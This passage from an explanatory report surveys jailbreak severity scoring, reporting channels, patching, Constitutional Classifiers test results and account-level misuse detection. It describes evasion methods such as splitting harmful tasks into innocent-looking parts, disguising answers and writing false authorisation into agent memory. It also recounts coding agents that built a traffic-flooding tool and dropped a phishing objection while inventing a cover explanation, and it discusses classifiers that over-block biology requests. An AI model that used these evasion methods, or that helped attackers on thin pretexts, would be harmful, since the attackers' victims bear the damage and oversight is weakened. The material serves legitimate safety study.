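- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work gets none.

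If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however widely it has spread. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones must already be an expert.

Adding scores can understate a jailbreak's severity. A jailbreak that revealed one devastating flaw in widely used software might get the highest score for capability gain and no points for breadth. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the total but not lower it. They might raise it for such a jailbreak, for one that will take a long time to patch, or for one that becomes more dangerous when combined with others. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

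CNAS had proposed a similar scheme a few days earlier, with four axes of its own.

| What the assessor asks | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it last through long conversations and tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
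| How many people can get it or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one answer out of a model is of limited help to someone who wants an agent to carry out an attack over several hours. CNAS also covers every field of misuse, while Anthropic's draft deals only with hacking.

The bigger difference is that CNAS wants the government to do the scoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models and recommend a response. That might be a patch, identity checks for users or, at the extreme, withdrawal of the model. The government could also protect likely victims, for example by better securing systems that a newly unlocked ability threatens.

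Both schemes rate what a jailbreak unlocks as well as how easily it spreads, which shifts attention from the technique to the harm. Neither alone would have ended the argument over Fable 5. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique gave no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0, but an official who believed it unlocked Mythos's abilities would have scored it near the top on the same axis. CNAS's process would at least have given the question to someone other than the company that wanted to sell the model, and required them to test it.

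### Reporting a jailbreak

A company can't patch a jailbreak it doesn't know about. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered outside researchers a definite way to report one. Both ran bug bounty programs that paid for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But participants had to be accepted first and sign a confidentiality agreement that stopped them from discussing even resolved findings without permission. The agreements also left it unclear whether a researcher could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

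Other companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argued that such problems need long-term work and directed people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as *Rapid Response* found. They also report that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI gives for such reports. The message included partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

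Both writers work with people who look for jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better terms, but the problem they complain about affects the speed of the cycle. A researcher with no safe channel may publish the jailbreak, sell it or keep quiet, and in each case attackers may have it before the company does. Companies may also prefer not to receive reports, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them for negligence, and a successful jailbreak undermines the claim that a model withstood testing.

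After the June order, Anthropic opened a different kind of channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic treats hacking more openly than weapons because of government pressure more than the severity of the risk.

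They would like an independent clearing house to take reports, grade them, tell every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for conventional software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on the companies choosing to respond.

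### The case for patching

A patch that attackers will eventually get round can still be worthwhile if it makes their project take more time than they are willing to spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) turns this idea into a detailed argument. A safety case sets out claims and evidence to show that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example is for an imaginary company worried about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need at least two weeks of effort to cause a large-scale disaster.

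The company pays testers to get harmful requests answered despite its safeguards, and records how long this takes them. This gives the evasion time, *E(r)*, the total time in days needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. If a novice would make *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model, *r* requests take *r/Q* days without safeguards and *r/Q + E(r)* days with them.

Suppose a novice's project needs 60 requests and the novice makes two a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after 120. Experts then estimate how many novices would keep going that long, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. Safeguards can be sufficient even if success remains possible, as long as enough novices give up first.

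Patching makes the safeguards harder to evade because an attacker can no longer rely on one jailbreak for a whole project. The hypothetical company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using newly found jailbreaks. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay. In tests, it patches after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, because a tester with a working jailbreak could otherwise get through the whole list of requests before the daily update.

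Clymer and colleagues also consider what happens if somebody releases a universal jailbreak that the company can't fix. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to rise above the limit, because novices still need time to finish their projects. The company has promised to respond within one month, by improving its safeguards or, failing that, by restricting access. These periods are illustrative and would differ for a real model.

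In a simpler calculation, attackers search for a jailbreak, use it until the company repairs the gap, and then start searching again. The share of time they have access is the repair time divided by the sum of the search and repair times. The last column shows how long they would need to accumulate 30 days of access.

| Search | Repair | Share of time with access | Time to get 30 days of access |
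|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 5 days | 20% | 150 days |
| 20 days | 1 day | 5% | 630 days |
| 2 days | 5 days | 71% | 42 days |
| 2 days | 1 day | 33% | 90 days |

Faster repair greatly reduces attackers' access when searches are slow, but when searches are quick, even a company that repairs every gap within a day leaves attackers with access a third of the time. If the UK institute could repeat its six-hour search on GPT-5.5 after every patch, it would have access 80% of the time against one-day repairs. Most attackers are less expert than the institute's staff and would take longer, but they can also use what others have found. A patch that blocks related attacks, as in *Rapid Response*, closes the present gap and also makes the next search longer.

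The calculation assumes that attackers stop searching while their current jailbreak works, which favors the company. If they kept searching and saved new jailbreaks for later, attackers who need two days to find one would never lose access to a company that needs five days for a repair. Keeping jailbreaks secret also helps attackers, since a company starts a repair only after it notices the problem, and a jailbreak used by thousands of people is much easier to notice than one a small group uses twice a month.

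The time an attacker needs also stops being a protection when it is short. A novice who needs months of advice may give up, but someone who needs a single answer can get it on the first day that a jailbreak works. Peng and colleagues think rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases, and Clymer and colleagues leave them as an open problem. Restricting access, their last resort when repair fails, can be quick. Fable 5 went offline less than five hours after the order arrived, but that also cut off what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of people.

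## Safeguards defined by the harm they prevent

A patch for one jailbreak usually leaves others working, so companies would rather have a safeguard that recognises harmful content whatever method the attacker uses. Anthropic has published detailed tests of one such safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained using written descriptions of harm. The argument for targeting attackers' goals assumes that a safeguard can detect what an attacker needs and that the burden on legitimate users is acceptable. The tests provide evidence on both assumptions.

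### From written rules to a classifier

The method described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and producing them in bulk. The harmless list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The researchers turn these lists into a working safeguard in five steps:

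1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software produces many versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or wrapping it in a known jailbreak. The label, harmful or harmless, stays the same because the meaning does.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
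4. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests and train the classifiers to tell the two groups apart.
5. They set a threshold, the score above which a classifier blocks. They choose the one that catches the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under a fixed limit.

The 2025 system has two classifiers. One checks the request before the model answers. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If an estimate passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Later in training, the researchers score each answer by its highest estimate so far, because the user will already have read any harmful text even if the answer ends harmlessly.

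A dangerous question has the same label whether it is written in French, in cipher or as a role-play, so the classifier can't do well just by memorising one wording. This makes the classifier mainly a harm-based safeguard, but it is partly technique-based because Sharma and colleagues also trained the first classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model.

### Testing the classifiers

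Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to test a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The testers tried to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details that an unguarded model usually gives. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, no tester submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail. The most successful testers mostly exploited the grading. Some toned a question down until it looked innocent, and others got answers so long that they happened to include details on the checklist.

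The prototype was far too strict to use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of harmless topics. It refused 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it wasn't trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the researchers measured this version's resistance to attack only with automated tests. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38%, which appear a few lines apart in the paper's summary, therefore describe different classifiers.

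A public challenge in 2025 produced universal jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. After the first seven questions, they each spent at least three more hours on the last. The grader also told them whether each answer was good enough. A real attacker would lack that help, and someone who needs a chatbot's advice on making a weapon may not be able to judge whether the advice is right.

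*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text and have the model put them back together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that a classifier checking only the answer would not flag it.

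The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added a first check that uses less. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the signals inside the main model as it writes. The model has already computed those signals, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

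The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested with paid attackers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
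| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the previous generation added about 24%, as in the 2025 paper. Its refusal rate was 0.05% over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate includes any harmful requests it correctly flagged, so the false positive rate is no higher than 0.05%.

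The gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Even at that rate, they would find one or none by luck alone roughly 12% of the time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find.

Paid volunteers are also not the strongest attackers. The zero for the third system in the table covers only universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

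### A learned boundary

These classifiers have the right target, but they only approximate it. The constitution may forbid help with purifying a restricted chemical, but the classifier scores text using patterns it learned from a finite set of examples, rather than applying that rule directly. Some harmful text will score below the threshold, and an attacker has to find it.

An attacker can search for a working attack by trial and error, because each attempt shows whether the system blocked it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated method that refines attacks this way and, the institute says, produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Software can check exactly whether an agent may send an email, but there is no exact check for whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon.

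Attackers still give something up when they search for a method that works, often including the quality of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, and it normally got 74% right. When they disguised the questions using two different attacks, its score fell to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two scores concerned the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find a disguise that harmed the model's answers less.

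Denying an attacker some of the detailed answers they need can also be enough to stop a long project. The most successful tester of the 2025 prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If building a weapon took ten steps, and the attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting the detailed answer each step required, the chance of completing all ten would be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar but more elaborate model and warn that real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. Under the same 60% assumption, an attacker who wants only one answer would still get it more often than not.

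### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts jailbroke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. For the second, they had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

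The institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was roughly as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would have given, so the institute's experts had evidently found ways to avoid the loss of quality.

The improvement did not extend to every kind of harm. Davies (2025) reported in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the institute's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much work a company does on its defences, and on which topics. More capable models were barely more resistant. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science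 test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it withstood attacks.

Davies, who works on the institute's attacks, called time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and the institute's methods have improved along with the defences. The second model faced a more experienced team than the first, which suggests that the fortyfold increase understates the improvement. But the figure compares only two models on one well-defended subject, so it is weak evidence about the average safeguard.

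Experts could still break safeguards against hacking quickly in 2026. They developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-turn agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

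According to OpenAI's documentation for the next model, GPT-5.6, as cited by the security vendor Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain on these tests, but it can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to get past the refusals, and a determined attacker needs only one request like the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse.

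### Fable 5's four categories and the safety margin

Hacking is harder for a harm-based classifier to handle than chemical weapons, because so many people do similar work for a living. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories. The table shows how it intended to treat each one when it published the list in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
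| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its security, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, studying how malware works | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

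Anthropic prohibits the activities in the first row because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, although it accepts that defenders regularly use some of them. In the second row, a legitimate request and a criminal one may differ only in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed.

Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so it will have to redraw the high-risk category as competitors release better models. A classifier also can't easily tell from a request how hard a flaw will be to find. These classifiers don't cover some harms, such as fraud and scams that involve no hacking, though other classifiers may.

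As a safety margin, the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless, including much of the low-risk category and some benign work. This margin catches harmful requests that look slightly more innocent than usual. It also limits what a weak jailbreak achieves, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and classified the bypass that Amazon reported in June 2026 as one.

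A wide margin works best against requests that the classifier interprets correctly but scores as borderline. It probably helps less against well-disguised requests. If the classifier misclassifies a request for malware as a request for a recipe, the score may fall well below even a cautious threshold.

### Did Fable 5 have a universal jailbreak?

Accounts of Fable 5 differ partly because people use "universal jailbreak" to mean different things. When Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026, it said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Other outside testers had found none that worked on long agentic tasks, but the UK institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first test. This seems to refer to the attack that, according to CNAS, the institute extended to longer tasks within days.

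Some accounts soon omitted that qualification. Quartz (2026), covering the model's suspension on 12 June, reported that Anthropic said none of the testers, including the UK institute, had found a universal jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic again said that nobody had found one.

Others claimed success by a looser standard. The week Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that some of the answers came from other models and the rest contained only general information already public. It also argued that persuading the model not to refuse leaves the separate classifiers in place, and that a real jailbreak would have to get past those and give meaningful help with something like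 a bioweapon.

On 16 June, 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks, said that 11 jailbreaks it already knew of had worked on Fable 5 on its first day. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so by this count Fable 5 was much harder to break than its predecessors. An unnamed partner of Anthropic's got no harmful answers when it tried 30 public techniques on single requests for hacking help. The two results need not conflict, because a jailbreak can work on some subjects and fail on the most heavily guarded ones.

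Even Anthropic's researchers use the term "universal jailbreak" in more than one way. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a jailbreak that consistently gets past safeguards on a majority of the target questions. They then report finding none in their final system because no attack produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But the one high-risk vulnerability they found had produced answers to at least six, a majority.

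By the end of June, nobody had publicly shown a jailbreak that unlocked a whole class of serious harm in Fable 5, but one expert team had come close within days. That length of time is more useful for estimating how much effort evasion takes than knowing only whether an attack succeeded. Comparable figures for later models may be harder to get. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, without first giving it to the institute.

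### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than malicious ones when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

The table repeats the calculation with other false positive rates. Three of these rates match refusal figures for Anthropic's classifiers, but the 95% and the number of malicious requests are invented.

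| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (2025 prototype) | 439,956 | 95 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% (later 2025 version) | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% (January 2026 version) | 500 | 95 | 16% |

Half the blocks would be correct only if the classifier wrongly blocked just one in about 10,500 harmless requests. A block is therefore weak evidence against the person who made the request. If the company in the 1% example banned an account after every block, it would ban about 105 innocent users for each attacker, assuming each request came from a different person.

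Whether the false positives are acceptable depends on how much they inconvenience users and how much harm the blocks prevent. If each mistaken block wastes a minute, the 9,999 blocks waste about 167 hours in total, or an hour and three-quarters for each malicious request stopped. That would be too much wasted time if the malicious requests were for rude jokes, but well worth it if even one of them would have led to a working weapon. Fable 5 makes each mistake less disruptive by passing the blocked request to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer.

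Five of the 100 malicious requests still get through, and the 95 people whose requests were blocked can try again. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, but a 95% catch rate still gives little protection against someone who can keep trying without consequences.

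The 0.05% is also an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. People who work near the forbidden subject encounter many more mistakes. In one of Anthropic's tests in 2025, retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

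Fable 5 went much further. At launch, its safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology, though they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. Anthropic blocked biology this broadly because it thought the model could give a weapons developer significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, and because harmful and useful biology overlap. For example, scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make some vaccines against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from a toxic component of snake venom.

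By August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. Blocks can fall because a classifier separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately, which doesn't reduce safety, or because it is more lenient, which lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the new classifier is more accurate and still generally blocks harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many of them it misses. Patients can now get help with lab results and students with their coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic does not yet consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

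## When the goal cannot be seen in the request

A safeguard can recognise a harmful request in French or in cipher because decoding the text reveals the harm, but it can't detect harm that was never in the text. If a locksmith and a burglar ask the same question about the same lock, a safeguard that reads only the question has to treat them alike. This is the strongest objection to the fourth premise, that a safeguard can detect what an attacker needs.

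An attacker can also divide a harmful project into parts that each look harmless alone. To catch either kind of attacker, a company has to check the user's other requests or identity. Both checks reduce honest users' privacy somewhat and take some of their time.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In March 2024 two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their argument has four steps:

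1. Whether an answer does harm usually depends on how somebody uses it.
2. The model doesn't know how somebody will use it, and an attacker can keep that information back.
3. To prevent the harmful uses, the model would have to refuse the harmless ones too.
4. For most kinds of help, that would cost far too much.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, where attackers put its answers to use.

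Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. Disinformation is similar. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise news stories accurately for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context afterwards. They cite social media research which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

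They allow a few exceptions to the first step, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The list could probably also include new ransomware, since hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it.

The second step was easier to accept in 2024, when a user typically asked for a piece of text and used it elsewhere. An agent that works for hours inside a computer network sees much more context, often including whose network it is. Attackers also reveal themselves, as TEMP.Zagros did when it showed Gemini the address of its control server. But an attacker can lie about what the agent sees, so the context helps only if the model weighs it sensibly or can check it.

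The third step is that refusal must be all or nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that to be sure of not helping bioterrorists, a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. Fable 5 came close to refusing that broadly at launch, but Anthropic's retrained biology classifier suggests that the wording of a request gives some information about its purpose. The prediction has held up better for professional research in fields such as virology, because requests for help with that research stayed blocked.

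Whether the fourth step holds depends on the kind of help. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They still think it's worthwhile for a model to refuse to make any nude images, because this burdens legitimate users much less than refusing to write emails would. The argument therefore depends on whether refusing would do more harm than helping, and either can be true.

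Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse has some use but can't be the main defence, so they disagree with O'Keefe less than the titles suggest.

### Logs from attackers' machines

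AI coding agents leave records of what their users type. In August 2026 Cisco Talos analysed a collection of these records from hackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that the hackers had exposed the records online through their own security mistakes.

Some of the users wanted an agent to write malicious software. Others wanted to run frauds or break-ins on a larger scale, and many were looking for unknown software flaws to report for a reward or to exploit. Few needed a clever jailbreak. Cisco Talos found no elaborate encoding, and users mostly got help by claiming to have permission. Often they only had to say that they owned the equipment, or that the work was for a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest. One fraudster wrote the claim into the agent's long-term memory, so every session began with the assurance that all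 targets were "pre-approved".

In one case, a user with little programming knowledge asked an agent for a tool to flood networks with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defences. The agent asked some questions about the target and then built the tool. The user didn't mention Android televisions until later, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them already. The agent then objected repeatedly, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

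In another case, a bulk emailer wanted to send an "account update" to tens of millions of addresses. The agent at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had no account with the sender. The emailer replied that the addresses came from their own old social network. The agent then dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for why the files carried the names of other companies.

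These two agents had evidence of what the user was doing but explained it away or noticed it too late. Better training might fix that, but it would do less against the operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into organisations, who gave their agents very little evidence of the goal. They split each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, described the tasks in neutral verbs and gave no agent the whole objective. Cisco Talos found several successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that any model had objected.

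Some models asked for proof. When a user wanted a company's systems tested, one model asked for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. Another time, it agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system. Sometimes, however, the user overcame such objections by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

Cisco Talos could not always tell attackers from defenders even when it read whole sessions, and a model that sees one request at a time has much less evidence. One user had an instruction file that listed the systems a client had authorised for testing, the ones that were off limits and the reward for each kind of flaw. Cisco Talos thought this user was a legitimate researcher. It was less sure about a Brazilian Portuguese speaker with 64 sessions, who kept test spreadsheets and supplied a report from a security company, but also had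 the agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website.

The logs have serious limits as evidence. Cisco Talos describes cases but gives no rates, so nobody can tell how often a claim of permission failed. The people in the sample were careless enough to expose their own records, and more careful attackers may behave differently. Cisco also sells security products, and it stands to gain if companies follow Biasini's advice to build their own guardrails instead of trusting the model's. But Google and Gambit Security found the same sorts of cover story in other records, so the basic observation is probably right.

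### Dividing a harmful task

Fraudsters who apply for remote jobs under false identities need cover letters and interview answers, just as honest applicants do. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses this case, which OpenAI had reported, to show how somebody can assemble a harmful project from harmless parts. The paper then measures how much an attacker gains by doing so.

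Their attacker has two models. One is weak but has no safeguards, and the attacker runs it privately. The other is much more capable but refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a harmful question into several that look innocent, the strong model answers the ones it is willing to, and the weak model combines the answers. The gain, which Brown and colleagues call misuse uplift, is

Δ = r_attack − r_weak,

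where r_attack is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model gets right alone.

To measure this, the researchers needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and that a well-guarded model would refuse to answer. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions, on which the weak model did little better than guessing. The table shows the share of these questions that an attacker answered correctly with the help of four strong models.

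| Strong model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Dividing the questions helped most against GPT-5, which had the strongest defences against ordinary jailbreaks. It helped less against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly.

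Even with this method, GPT-5 declined about half of the partial questions. When Brown and colleagues split up questions that a model would answer outright, the final answers were worse. The method helped less with questions about hacking than with questions about biology. And because a guess at a multiple-choice question is sometimes right, the scores are weak evidence of whether anyone could complete a real project this way.

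The researchers then tried to detect the attacker. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An off-the-shelf classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of divided questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

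Next, they gave the detector a user's history. It picked out up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests and assessed them together. The trained classifier's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

Which requests a detector keeps matters because an attacker can hide harmful requests among harmless ones. A detector that reads only the latest requests drops an old one once the attacker has sent enough harmless ones after it. Keeping the most suspicious requests makes this harder, but false alarms still rose considerably when attackers diluted their requests with harmless ones. The experiment also used simulated users, each a random mixture of test questions, and real people's histories would be messier.

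Attackers divided their work in this way in an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. According to Brown and colleagues, the attackers split multi-stage intrusions into requests that each seemed plausible alone, and kept track of the whole across sessions. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved, which Brown and colleagues take as evidence that a company can act on accounts even when single requests look innocent. That seems fair, although Anthropic didn't say how the attackers had spread their work over accounts, and such a report can't include campaigns that nobody noticed.

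### Judging the account

An invented example shows why a user's history can help. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a certain kind of question is three times as common among attackers as among everyone else. One such question raises the chance that its sender is an attacker from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is too low to justify action. Eight such questions from one user, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, and raise the chance to about 40%. But if the attacker spreads the eight questions evenly over four accounts, the chance for each account is only about 0.09%.

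Assuming that the questions are independent overstates the evidence against the person asking. A professional security tester may ask all eight in a morning for the same job, so eight are hardly more suspicious than one. A history of requests is therefore good for telling attackers from the general public, but much worse for telling them from people who do similar work honestly.

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless expect reviews of accounts to work much better than refusals. Analysts may have hundreds of requests to examine and can take their time. They can also match an account to an attack that has already happened, for example by finding that a disinformation campaign used text the model wrote for that account. This is strong evidence of intent, but it comes too late to prevent the attack.

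Attackers may try to escape a review by switching accounts. Brown and colleagues point out that each new account takes effort and may require another payment method or proof of identity, and that the switching itself can look unusual. They suggest making disposable accounts harder to open, which would also inconvenience honest new users.

Account monitoring also means keeping what customers type, sometimes for human reviewers to read, and a law firm or hospital may have good reasons to object. A mistaken ban also does more damage than a mistaken refusal, because it cuts a customer off from the whole service. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that when your company is in the middle of an attack, you can't risk "getting your account flagged".

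### When safeguards block the defenders

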